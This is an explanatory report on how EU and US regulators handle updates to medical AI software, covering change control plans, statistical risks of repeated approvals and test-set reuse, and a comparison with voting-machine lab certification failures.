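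The AI Act now includes a similar rule. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the modified system stays with its current user. The EU's general rules on software updates can miss that case. For systems that continue to learn after sale, however, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

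This exception less clearly covers the program with monthly locked releases, which does not learn while in use. But the Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment, so the result is probably the same.

The device regulation has no such exception, and Article 43(4) does not amend it. MDCG tries to close the gap by interpretation, advising that a change determined in advance under Article 43(4) should not count as a change to the certified device under section 4.10 either. The plan must specify the changes clearly, state the performance expected at the start, and describe how the manufacturer will validate and manage later changes. More detailed EU guidance will probably follow work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, an association of national authorities.

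### Why a notified body might ignore the guidance

MDCG 2025-6 states that it is not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Hogan Lovells welcomes the document's interpretation but doubts that all notified bodies will follow it. Section 4.10 still requires them to assess changes that may affect safety or performance, and the firm thinks the Court's case law has increased their risk of liability. If the software missed a stroke after a planned update, the patient's lawyers could argue that the notified body had failed to assess the update as section 4.10 requires. MDCG 2025-6 is only a set of answers to frequently asked questions, so it would be a poor defence if the judge read section 4.10 literally.

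That worry is reasonable after PIP, but the *Schmitt* judgment gives it only limited support, because the case concerned what a notified body must do when it has evidence that a device may not comply. A planned update that performs as expected provides no such evidence, though an alarm showing that accuracy had fallen below the agreed minimum would. A notified body that did nothing about such an alarm would be in a much worse position.

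The older VDE argument may protect a notified body better than the official guidance does. The guidance says that a planned update is not a change under section 4.10, which is hard to reconcile with a model that now gives different answers. Prinz and colleagues accept that the update is a significant change but argue that the body has already approved it. Section 4.10 requires approval, and approving a detailed plan is at least a form of that. A court could still reject this argument, particularly if the plan was vague about how the model might change.

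Hogan Lovells expects the exception to cover only gradual changes that leave the functions and intended use substantially the same. On that reading, the February update in the table would be the most likely to qualify, and the April update would almost certainly be excluded.

### The law in late 2026

Under the original AI Act, the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices would have applied from August 2027. BVMed, a German association of device manufacturers, asked for at least 24 more months in *Simplification* (2025), warning that established and safe devices might otherwise disappear from the market. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to a delay of twelve months, to 2 August 2028. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval at the end of June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial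 intelligence* (2026).

The delay occurred partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

Article 43(4) applies to high-risk systems, and because of the delay, AI in medical devices will not legally count as high-risk until August 2028. Until then, manufacturers of learning software who want changes approved in advance have to rely on the device regulation alone, with the VDE argument and whatever their notified body will accept.

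By 2028 the exception for planned changes may no longer come from the AI Act. Industry associations wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through the device rules alone. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the final agreement rejected this and kept both sets of rules, but allowed the European Commission to switch off duties that duplicate one another. The Commission's separate proposal of December 2025 to revise the device regulations would still achieve much of what the industry wanted. It would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act that applies to them only to a limited extent, leaving the device rules as the main framework. Article 43(4) would then probably stop applying to devices directly, and manufacturers would depend on what the revised device rules said about planned changes.

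The German Medical Association (2026) asked legislators either to drop the transfer or to write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the device regulation, because it feared legal uncertainty and reduced patient safety. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's text, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The full Parliament planned to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Whatever the result, Parliament and the member states still had to agree on a final law.

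The proposal would also make notified bodies' timelines more predictable, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. In *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, Gemmell (2026) still blames a shortage of notified bodies for the backlog of applications, so those timelines could be difficult to meet. If manufacturers submitted a retrained model every month for each of 500 programs, the 51 medical device bodies the Commission counted would face 6,000 extra decisions a year, or about ten a month each. Approving one plan per program would remove most of that work, though someone would still have to check that manufacturers were following their plans.

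### Too cautious or too lax

Prinz and colleagues thought that the German position, which bars software that keeps learning in use, held back innovation by denying patients products that could adapt to new equipment and a wider range of people. A locked model can become less accurate as the images it receives change. Prinz and colleagues did not estimate the size of this harm, and a manufacturer can avoid much of it by retraining the model and submitting the new version. The ban does the most harm where occasional updates cannot replace continuous learning, such as when software adjusts to one patient.

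The charge of laxity partly concerns what the reform would allow. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, which is a reason to discount the warning somewhat. But the German Medical Association, which has no similar financial stake, shares the concern about the AI Act exemptions.

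Competition helps explain why the notified bodies refused learning software jointly. A single body that turned it away while others accepted it would lose clients, but a joint position greatly reduces that risk. Refusing a whole category also carries little legal risk, while certifying a harmful program might carry a lot. Notified bodies can therefore be strict about unfamiliar software and still be careless in routine work. The fake hip and the audits of PIP both involved familiar kinds of product.

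The 2022 refusal was too broad, because a manufacturer can put firm limits on some learning systems. The 2024 condition is more sensible. Caution remains justified for image-reading software that changes inside a hospital without anyone testing the new model. The case for delaying planned retraining is much weaker when the manufacturer tests each locked version on fresh data and the notified body can inspect the results.

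Laxity is more likely among updates that manufacturers classify as minor. Auditors could regularly sample these updates, run the old and new versions on the same scans, and compare the answers. They would also benefit from knowing about problems in hospitals. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that a trade group has asked for notified bodies to have access to Eudamed, the EU's medical device database, so that they can focus their checks where the risks are greatest.

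## Medical AI in the United States and the approval of changes in advance

A December 2022 law gave predetermined change control plans a firm legal basis in the United States. Under these plans, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a device's planned updates together with the device. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes, but the American one already applies to medical devices.

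Under a plan approved in advance, the manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether an update has passed. Statisticians, some of them FDA employees, have shown that this process can fail even when the manufacturer is honest. Small losses in performance that the tests permit can add up over many updates, and a set of test patients becomes less informative each time developers learn from the results.

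### The law and the guidance

Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. De Novo classification is for less risky devices that have no predicate. Under all three routes, a manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

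The FDA proposed an exception in a discussion paper in April 2019, and Congress later wrote it into law as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change consistent with an approved plan needs no new application. The FDA may require the manufacturer to meet set performance levels, keep the labelling accurate as the device changes, and give notice if the device stops working as intended. The section isn't limited to AI, and Ketryx's *A Complete Guide to the FDA’s AI/ML Guidance for Medical Devices* lists a draft guidance from August 2024 on plans for medical devices in general.

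The FDA published detailed advice for AI devices in December 2024, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024). It issued a new edition under the same title on 18 August 2025, according to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (National Law Review, 2025). The current edition (FDA, 2025) still recommends a three-part plan and covers all three routes to market. Manufacturers do not have to follow the guidance and may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

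It is hard to tell how many manufacturers have used this option. PR Urgent's *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026), a company press release, counts 1,451 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025, including a record 295 that year. That total includes devices with and without plans. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA said only that most of the applications with plans it had reviewed were for machine-learning devices.

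The FDA is still working out how to regulate devices that change after approval. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on topics including how to monitor them once they are on sale (FDA, 2026). PostToday (2026), a Thai news site, described a concern that devices which keep learning may not stay as safe or effective as they were when assessed. AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026). Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has issued its own guidance on change control plans for software, so other countries may move in the same direction.

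### The three parts of a plan

ContaCT is a program that checks CT scans of the brain for blocked blood vessels and alerts a specialist when it detects a possible blockage. The FDA allowed it onto the market in 2018. In the manufacturer's study, it flagged 87% of the scans with a blockage (its sensitivity) and passed over 89% of the scans without one (its specificity). The maker of a similar program might want to retrain it on new scans and make it work with a second company's scanner.

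A manufacturer's plan would begin with a description of modifications, in which the manufacturer lists each change, the reason for it and the performance it expects. The manufacturer also states how often it will update the program, whether staff or software will release the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

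The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers four subjects:

- **Data:** where the new scans will come from, how doctors will establish the right answer for each one, and how the company will keep test scans away from the developers.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain number of new scans or a drop in accuracy.
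- **Performance evaluation:** the measures, the statistical tests and the results an update must achieve. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version.
- **Updates:** how the new version will reach hospitals, what their staff will learn about it, and how the manufacturer will watch for problems afterwards.

The last part of the plan is an impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the tests control those risks, and considers how the changes affect one another. The manufacturer must also describe the cumulative effect of making all the changes. For example, retraining the model and using a new scanner might each be harmless alone but cause errors together.

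If an update misses its targets and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That is sensible when a computer crashes during the test, but the manufacturer decides what the cause was. Repeating the test also makes a lucky pass more likely. A harmful update that has a 5% chance of passing one test has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests.

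If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. But the agency would have to discover the departure. The manufacturer produces the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but keeps it in its own records. If it later applies for some other change, it should summarise the updates it has made, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

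### What a plan cannot cover

Changes under a plan must leave the device within its intended use, and a device with 510(k) clearance must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The indications for use describe the patients and conditions a device is for, and the FDA thinks most changes to them are too hard to judge in advance. It may accept narrow exceptions, such as a change that names an additional compatible device.

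The FDA illustrates these limits with hypothetical products, including software that analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors. The software's plan allows new smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification, so the manufacturer can add two phones after testing them. Using a heat-sensing camera would need a new application because the plan does not mention that technology. A version for patients to use would also need one, because it brings risks that nobody considered when the FDA approved the plan.

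A change that is missing from the plan can need an application even if it works well. In another example, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and the manufacturer trains it to detect collapsed lungs as well. The new function is as accurate as the old one but still needs an application. A planned change can need one too if the manufacturer cannot follow its own protocol. The maker of a program that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned but has to use a different method of establishing the correct answers, so it can no longer rely on the plan.

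Software that updates itself is eligible for advance approval of changes, in contrast to the position German notified bodies took in 2022. The FDA suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before applying. Approval is not guaranteed, because the FDA will consider the device's risks and the agency's own experience with such plans.

### Outside reviewers and fabricated laboratory data

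FDA staff make the decisions that private notified bodies make in Europe. The agency accredits outside organisations to review some 510(k) applications for devices of low or moderate risk, but these reviewers only recommend a decision. Testing laboratories have a larger role, particularly in testing physical properties such as electrical safety or whether a material irritates the body. Manufacturers usually choose and pay the laboratories, as in Europe.

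In February 2024 the FDA warned device makers that it was receiving more unreliable data from outside laboratories, many of them in China and India. Some results were fabricated, and others were copied from other companies' applications. The agency cannot authorise a device on data it does not trust, so even a manufacturer deceived by its laboratory could be refused authorisation. The FDA urged manufacturers to vet their laboratories and verify the results themselves. In September 2024 it sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories about poor oversight of their safety studies.

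These warnings mainly concern conventional laboratory tests. AI manufacturers often test their own models on scans they have collected, and the guidance does not require an outside laboratory to repeat the test after each update. The FDA does ask manufacturers how they will ensure that data are authentic and prevent tampering. But copied results are easiest to spot when one reader sees applications from many companies. Under a plan, each manufacturer keeps the results of its later updates, so FDA reviewers cannot compare them.

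### How permitted losses add up

An update that is slightly worse in one respect may still be worth having. A model that misses a few more blockages but raises far fewer false alarms might help a hospital whose doctors have started to ignore the alarms. Regulators can allow such updates by setting a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that still counts as "no worse". Drug researchers have long known that repeatedly comparing new drugs with existing ones under such a margin can lead to steadily worse treatments, a problem they call bio-creep.

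Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem for medical AI. They call an update acceptable if it is no more than a set margin worse than a reference model on every measure, and better on at least one. In symbols, a new model f′ is an acceptable replacement for f if

m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε_k for every measure k, and m_k(f′) > m_k(f) for at least one k,

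where m_k is the model's true performance on measure k and ε_k is the margin for that measure.

Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 0.02. Its first update lowers sensitivity to 0.88 and raises specificity slightly, so it is acceptable. The second lowers sensitivity to 0.86, again with a small gain in specificity, and is acceptable compared with the version before it. After ten such updates, sensitivity is 0.70. The program now misses 300 of every 1,000 patients with a blockage instead of 100, although every update met the rule.

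This is the worst case under the rule. In practice, a manufacturer estimates performance from a sample, and an update that loses the full margin would usually fail a statistical test. But an update that loses half the margin can pass if the sample is large enough, and the same decline then takes twice as many updates.

Harmful updates can also pass by chance. Suppose a manufacturer proposes fifty harmful updates over several years and tests each one independently at the 5% level, so that each has a 5% chance of passing. On average, 2.5 will pass, and the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This problem is more serious for software than for drugs, because fifty versions of a model are far easier to produce than fifty drugs.

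### The original version or the latest one

Feng and colleagues compared several policies for approving updates. "Baseline" tests each update against the original model, while "Reset" tests it against the latest approved model. Neither policy limits how often mistakes happen over a long series of updates, though both seem reasonable.

The researchers therefore defined two error rates that cover a whole series. The bad approval count is the expected number of bad approvals within a fixed period, where a bad approval means a model that is unacceptable compared with any model approved earlier. The alternative, the bad approval and benchmark ratios, tolerates more mistakes when the product is clearly improving. It relies on benchmarks, which are approved models that a test has found to be better than the previous benchmark. Within the period, the two ratios are

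bad approvals ÷ (1 + new benchmarks), and bad benchmarks ÷ (1 + new benchmarks).

Dividing by the number of approvals would have been simpler, but a manufacturer could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two models that are each acceptable compared with the other. These harmless approvals would make the bad ones look rare. New benchmarks are harder to collect because each one has to show an improvement.

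For each error rate, the researchers designed a policy that keeps it below a chosen level. Both policies test an update against the approved models in order, from the oldest to the newest, and stop at the first failure. They also treat the permitted error as a budget. Each new test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again once the test is far enough in the past. The policy based on ratios also gains budget whenever it finds a new benchmark.

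The researchers then simulated a program with two measures, sensitivity and specificity, and a margin of five percentage points on each. In one simulation, every proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. In another, the proposed models improved for fifteen steps, then switched between declining and improving every ten steps. The table gives the average sensitivity of the model in use at the end. Specificity was almost the same.

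| Policy | Updates that slowly get worse | Updates that improve and decline in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Reset: compare with the latest model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline: compare with the original model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Limit the bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Limit the bad approval and benchmark ratios | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Reset lost more than seven points when updates slowly got worse, because each model only had to be close to its predecessor. Baseline avoided most of that loss but did badly when models first improved and then declined, because a model could lose much of the earlier gain and still compare well with the weak original. In that simulation, Baseline averaged up to 6.3 bad approvals in a fifteen-step period, compared with 0.02 for Reset. The two policies with error limits did well in both cases.

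The more cautious policies are slower to approve good updates. In a simulation where every proposed update was four points better than the model in use, all the policies that allowed updates ended at about 80% sensitivity. But averaged over the whole period, sensitivity was 75.3% under the limit on bad approvals, 77.1% under Reset and 79.0% when the policy simply approved everything. The averages were lower under the cautious policies because patients who came in while a better model awaited approval were assessed with the older one.

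The FDA's recommendation to compare each version with both the original and the latest would prevent the fall from 0.90 to 0.70, because with a margin of 0.02, sensitivity could not drop below 0.88. But the program could still lose later improvements. If its sensitivity first rose to 0.95, three updates could lower it to 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89, and each would pass both comparisons. A manufacturer could prevent this by also comparing each update with the best earlier version.

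Some plans would avoid the problem by requiring updates to improve performance. In the FDA's example of a program that assists with shoulder ultrasound scans, an update must be significantly better in both sensitivity and specificity. As a further safeguard, Section 515C requires a manufacturer that uses the program as a predicate for another device to compare that device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. This protection ends once the FDA clears the modified program in a new 510(k) application, because the modified program can then serve as a predicate.

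### When the patients change too

The simulations above assume that patients, scanners and medical practice stay the same, and that the manufacturer keeps receiving new cases with known answers. Feng and colleagues also tested a harder case, in which the proposed models were worse on average but looked better at certain times. The policy that limits bad approvals then ended with a specificity of 63.2%, compared with 77.2% if the original model was never updated. The researchers designed the shifts to cause trouble, so the gap doesn't predict how much specificity would be lost in practice. But manufacturers often want to update a model because its patients have changed.

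Jean Feng, the lead researcher, proposed a more flexible method a year later. In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), the approval system weights strategies, from cautious to optimistic, by how well each has worked on recent data. It can also abstain, which would mean leaving a scan to a doctor without the program's advice. Each abstention counts as a fixed loss. If the patient population changes only gradually, the system's average loss cannot exceed that fixed loss by more than a chosen margin.

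The guarantee is useful only if abstaining is reasonably safe. It may be safe in an emergency department with a radiologist on duty, but a small hospital might have bought the program because it has no radiologist at night. The method also needs a correct answer for every monitored case, and hospitals may not have one for patients the program cleared.

Feng and colleagues suggested a simpler safeguard in 2019. Human experts could analyse the product thoroughly every couple of years, while an automatic policy handled the updates in between. This would give the FDA or an outside body a regular chance to notice a decline in performance without approving every release.

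### Why one test set wears out

To test an update, a manufacturer needs scans for which doctors have established the right answer. These are expensive, so the manufacturer may want to reuse them for every update. But any sample has peculiarities, and if the developers see the score after each change and keep the changes that raise it, they will keep some that improve results only for the patients in that sample.

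Picking the best score is enough to mislead. If twenty models all have a true sensitivity of 0.90 and make their errors independently, the best of them will typically score about 0.93 on a test set of 300 patients with blockages. A manufacturer that reported this score would be claiming a three-point improvement that does not exist.

When developers choose all their models before seeing any results, a larger test set solves the problem at a fairly modest cost. For one fixed model and n independent cases, the probability that its error rate in the test differs from its true error rate by more than τ is at most 2e^(−2nτ²). For T models, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most T times as large. To keep it below δ, the test set needs

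n ≥ ln(2T/δ) / (2τ²)

cases. With a tolerance τ of 0.02 and a failure probability δ of 5%, one model needs about 4,600 cases and twenty models need about 8,400. If the measure is sensitivity, all of these have to be patients who have the disease. A manufacturer that found blockages in one scan out of ten would have to collect about 84,000 scans.

Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019) explain why this formula fails when developers use the results of one test to build the next model. It counts only the twenty models they built and ignores the many others they might have built had the earlier results been different. Their paper describes ease.ml/meter, a system that warns developers when repeated use is making a test set unreliable. The simplest remedy is to collect a fresh test set for each of the twenty steps, but that takes about 167,000 cases, or roughly 8,400 per step, which few medical device companies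 could afford.

Telling developers less about the results greatly reduces the number of test cases needed. If they learn only whether each model passed, their choices branch in two after every test, which gives about a million possible models over twenty steps. The number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of models, so allowing for a million possible models instead of twenty raises it only from 8,400 to about 22,000. This assumes the developers have no other source of information about the test set, such as a colleague who has seen the scans.

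### A test that answers only yes or no

Feng returned to the problem with a doctor from her university and four FDA scientists. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to reuse much smaller test sets. Developers learn only whether an update passed, and the procedure limits the probability of approving even one unacceptable update.

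The standard correction divides the permitted error among all the possible tests in the tree, which leaves so little for each that good updates often fail. The researchers improved on this by recycling error, so that when an update passes, its share moves to later tests. This is safe because the aim is to avoid any bad approval. Approving a good update uses up none of the permitted error, and after a bad approval the procedure has already failed, so later mistakes do not count.

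They saved more by accounting for how similar the updates are. Successive versions of a model share most of their training data and tend to make the same errors, so testing fifteen versions creates far fewer separate chances for a lucky pass than testing fifteen unrelated models. In the most effective version of the method, the manufacturer also specifies in advance exactly how it would update the model if it ignored the test results. The procedure uses these hypothetical models for comparison but never releases them or reveals their scores. The closer the real updates are to the hypothetical ones, the easier it is for a good update to pass.

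To check the protection, the researchers simulated a developer trying to exploit a test set of 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so all fifty proposed updates were unacceptable. A naive procedure that hid the scores and gave only yes-or-no answers, without correcting for repeated testing, approved at least one of them in 75% of the runs. By the end, its approvals implied that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average. AUC measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. The corrected procedures also made the test stricter, which kept the chance of a bad approval to the intended 10%.

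Another simulation measured how many good updates were approved. With 800 test cases and up to fifteen updates, the standard correction approved two on average, and the final model had an AUC of 0.75. The version with hypothetical models approved 5.5 on average, and the final model had an AUC of 0.80. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive-care records, where the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure half an hour ahead, but the differences were smaller.

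The procedure needs someone to keep the scores from the developers. Under an FDA plan, this person is usually another employee of the same company. The FDA asks manufacturers that intend to reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it, but lets them choose the method. An outside laboratory could do this job well by holding the scans and returning only a pass or a fail. This arrangement would also suit the operators of public AI leaderboards, whose test sets also become less reliable with reuse. However, a "fail" alone would give developers little help in finding out what went wrong.

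### Learning, potential and retention

Replacing the test data for each update avoids overuse but makes the results harder to compare. If the new version scores higher on new patients, the model may have improved or the patients may have been easier to diagnose. Five FDA scientists tried to separate these explanations in *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026). They proposed three measures for models that a manufacturer updates in distinct steps. Write S(model, data) for a model's score on a test set. Then:

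- **Learning** = S(new model, new data) − S(old model, new data). This is the improvement on current patients that comes from changing the model.
- **Potential** = S(old model, old data) − S(old model, new data). This is how much performance would have dropped if the manufacturer had left the model alone.
- **Retention** = Σ w_v × S(new model, data from step v), summed over all earlier steps. This is a weighted average of the new model's scores on old test sets.

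The weights in the retention formula add up to one, and older test sets get smaller weights. For a new model at step V, the weight w_v of the test set from step v is proportional to e^(−λ(V−1−v)). The scientists set λ to 0.5, so the most recent old test set counts about 1.6 times as much as the one before it.

Suppose the blockage program is on its second update, and hospitals have begun to use the new scanner. The previous model scored 0.85 on the previous test set but only 0.78 on the new one, so potential is 0.07. The updated model scores 0.84 on the new test set, so learning is 0.06. The update recovered most of the performance that the previous model lost with the new scanner, even though the drop in the headline score from 0.85 to 0.84 makes it look like a bad update. The change in the headline score always equals learning minus potential.

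Suppose the updated model scores 0.83 on the previous test set and 0.75 on the original one. Retention is 0.62 × 0.83 + 0.38 × 0.75, or about 0.80. How much the low score on the original patients matters depends on whether hospitals still treat people like them, and it may not matter at all if they no longer use the old scanners.

Burgon and colleagues tested the measures on X-ray images, which they divided into patient populations by source and imaging method. When one population gradually replaced another, learning closely followed potential and retention stayed stable. When they repeated the experiment but allowed only the model's last layer to change, learning stayed below potential and performance slowly declined. A manufacturer that saw this pattern would know that its model was adapting too little, because retention showed no sign of forgetting.

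With a faster change between three populations, the model scored highest at the second update, largely because the test patients were easier. At the next update a new population arrived and the score fell, although the model had learned a great deal and did better on its old test sets. Someone looking only at the headline scores would probably have wrongly preferred the second update.

These small experiments used one type of neural network on one classification task, with four updates and 300 test patients at each step. Half the patients always had the disease, so the experiments did not test what happens when a disease becomes more or less common. The scientists also knew when each population would arrive, whereas a manufacturer may discover a change in its patients only after performance has dropped. The measures come with no thresholds for rejecting an update, and the right value of λ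 depends on how quickly old data stop being relevant. Measuring retention also requires testing each new model on old test sets, which will gradually become less reliable if the manufacturer shows its developers the scores.

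## Voting machines and software changed after testing

Under federal rules for American voting machines, a laboratory and a federal agency must approve even small changes, and any unapproved change voids the machine's certificate. The FDA, by contrast, lets a manufacturer with an approved plan update its medical device without asking again. The voting machine rules have not always worked. Before 2006, the manufacturer Diebold put uncertified software into polling places in Georgia and California. Between 2006 and 2008, one laboratory failed to gain accreditation and another lost it for several months, largely because they lacked sound test methods.

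### From guidelines to certificate

Until 2006, the National Association of State Election Directors (NASED) ran the national testing programme without federal funding. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) then took over. Congress had created the EAC through the Help America Vote Act of 2002, after the disputed 2000 presidential election. The EAC publishes guidelines for voting systems, accredits the laboratories that test against them, and issues the certificates. Before the EAC accredits a laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluates it through its own accreditation programme, NVLAP.

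The guidelines are voluntary, so federal certification is mandatory only where state law requires it. States may also test systems against their own requirements, and may hire the same laboratories to do it.

Under the EAC's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0*, a manufacturer chooses an accredited laboratory and names it in its application. The laboratory tries to break into the system and reads at least 1% of its source code to judge whether the system is ready for testing. It then writes a test plan for the EAC to approve, tests the system against the guidelines, and reports the results. If EAC staff accept the report, the agency certifies one version of the system in specific configurations.

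Voting machine manufacturers pay the laboratories, much as factories in Gujarat paid their auditors. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission limits payment to services needed for the testing and forbids fees that depend on the result.

### Why Ciber failed to gain accreditation

The EAC needed laboratories before NIST had finished evaluating any, so in 2006 it offered interim accreditation to those that had worked for NASED. An assessor, Steven Freeman, visited two of them in Huntsville, Alabama, that July. Wyle Laboratories tested the machines that voters used. Ciber tested the software that combined the machines' totals and had also taken over the review of the machines' source code.

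*Interim Accreditation Independent Test Authorities (ITA) Assessment Report* (Freeman, 2006) found that Ciber could not follow its own quality procedures. Ciber had no standard test methods and used either the manufacturer's tests or new ones written for each product. Its reports described so little that a reader could not tell whether the testing was complete. Comparing the two laboratories' reports showed that sometimes neither had run a test, because each expected the other to do it.

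Ciber's practice director blamed head office for not allowing staff enough time for quality management. That suggests a lack of resources, but Ciber's use of the manufacturers' tests also let manufacturers influence how strictly it examined their products.

In February 2007 the EAC's executive director sent Ciber a list of 31 points, most of which still required work. According to Wilkey (2007), Ciber had to produce methods for testing security and accuracy, and records showing that its testers were qualified. It also needed a procedure for checking the software on any machine that a manufacturer had set up, because otherwise a laboratory might test a different version from the one it was supposed to certify. Ciber said it had been unaware of many of the requirements and had expected Wyle to cover them.

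The EAC ended Ciber's application in June 2007 for a narrower reason. Its chair told state officials that Ciber had failed to report a change in key staff (Davidson, 2007). An EAC staff memo named two former employees, including the practice director (EAC, 2007).

The public did not learn of Ciber's problems until January 2007, although the EAC had received Freeman's findings before the November 2006 elections. A critic quoted in InternetNews' *Feds Failed to Warn on Flawed E-Vote Lab* accused the agency of deferring too much to the industry. The delay deprived counties of a reason to check their machines more carefully, but it is weak evidence that the industry had captured the EAC, which was withholding accreditation from Ciber at the time. Ciber later improved enough for NIST (2008) to recommend it. The EAC's *Commission Accredits Fifth Voting System Test Lab* (2008) reports that the agency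 accredited Ciber in October 2008 and required observers at its tests.

### Why SysTest lost its accreditation

NVLAP's assessors found serious problems at SysTest Labs of Denver in March 2008, when the lab already had full accreditation. Route Fifty's *Lab certifying voting equipment failed to meet requirements* (2008) reported that by August NVLAP had decided to send observers to the lab's tests. NVLAP suspended SysTest on 28 October, a week before the presidential election, and the EAC followed three days later.

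eWeek's *Voters Take to Polls with Uncertified Voting Machines* lists the grounds as failure to create and validate test methods, improper documentation and unqualified staff. SysTest called the suspension "procedural in nature". That understates the problem, because a laboratory that has not validated a test doesn't know whether it would detect a fault.

The suspension applied to systems that SysTest was testing for future elections. Machines already in use that November had been certified under other programmes, so the suspension is not evidence that they miscounted votes. The EAC lifted the suspension in March 2009, according to its list of accredited laboratories. The company, now called SLI Compliance, still tests voting systems. In June 2026 the EAC certified a Hart InterCivic system that SLI had tested, according to an EAC bulletin.

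The accreditors also had weaknesses. In its 2008 report *Federal Programs for Accrediting Laboratories That Test Voting Systems*, GAO, Congress's audit office, found that NIST had not specified the qualifications its technical assessors needed. Two of the first four accredited laboratories had passed assessments that were not linked to the latest voting standards.

The EAC has since published "test assertions", which break each guideline into specific conditions that a laboratory can test. They address a weakness found at both Ciber and SysTest, and make it harder for a manufacturer's interpretation of a vague requirement to determine what a laboratory tests.

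### One manufacturer, two contracts

In August 2007 Sequoia Voting Systems applied for certification of a new system and named iBeta as its lead laboratory. It had separately contracted SysTest to test several components, including touch-screen machines and ballot scanners. SysTest disclosed the arrangement to the EAC that September, after more than 1,450 hours of work.

In letters published by the EAC (2007), SysTest and the EAC disagreed about whether a manufacturer could hire two laboratories. SysTest argued that the manual did not forbid this, and that Sequoia had done it under the NASED programme to spread the workload. The EAC replied that the manual required manufacturers to select one laboratory and forbade them to replace it without permission. SysTest had a point about the wording, since hiring a second laboratory is not obviously the same as replacing the first.

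The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) had the better argument about independence. A manufacturer that divides testing among laboratories can choose which one examines its weakest component. The division may also leave gaps that no laboratory is responsible for, as happened with Ciber and Wyle. The EAC ordered a halt to unfinished testing and told Sequoia to let iBeta review SysTest's work. It objected to the appearance of influence over the testing, but did not accuse Sequoia of obtaining a false result.

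### Uncertified software in Georgia and California

In 2002 Georgia bought about 20,000 touch-screen voting machines from Diebold for statewide use. Some of them froze during preparations for the November election, and Diebold's workers installed a patch that had not gone through federal testing. State officials later said that the patch changed the Windows operating system but not the vote-counting program. But a change to an operating system can affect the programs that run on it, so a laboratory should have tested the two together.

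Republicans won upset victories in that election's races for governor and US senator. Some critics later alleged that the patch had altered the results, but they have produced no proof. The machines kept no paper record of each vote, so a recount could not show whether it had done so. Georgia later switched to paper ballots, and in 2020 a hand count of about five million of them confirmed the winner of the presidential race.

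California discovered in 2003 that Diebold had installed uncertified software in Alameda County. Secretary of State Kevin Shelley ordered an audit, which found software without state certification in all 17 counties that used Diebold's equipment. The audit showed that the company had broken the certification rules but did not find that any election result was wrong. In 2004 Shelley banned one of Diebold's touch-screen models, and the company agreed to pay $2.6 million to settle a lawsuit.

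### What California found in certified systems

In 2007 a new secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned a review of voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. All the systems had passed federal and state certification. Teams led by University of California researchers attacked the machines, read their source code, and examined their documentation and accessibility to disabled voters.

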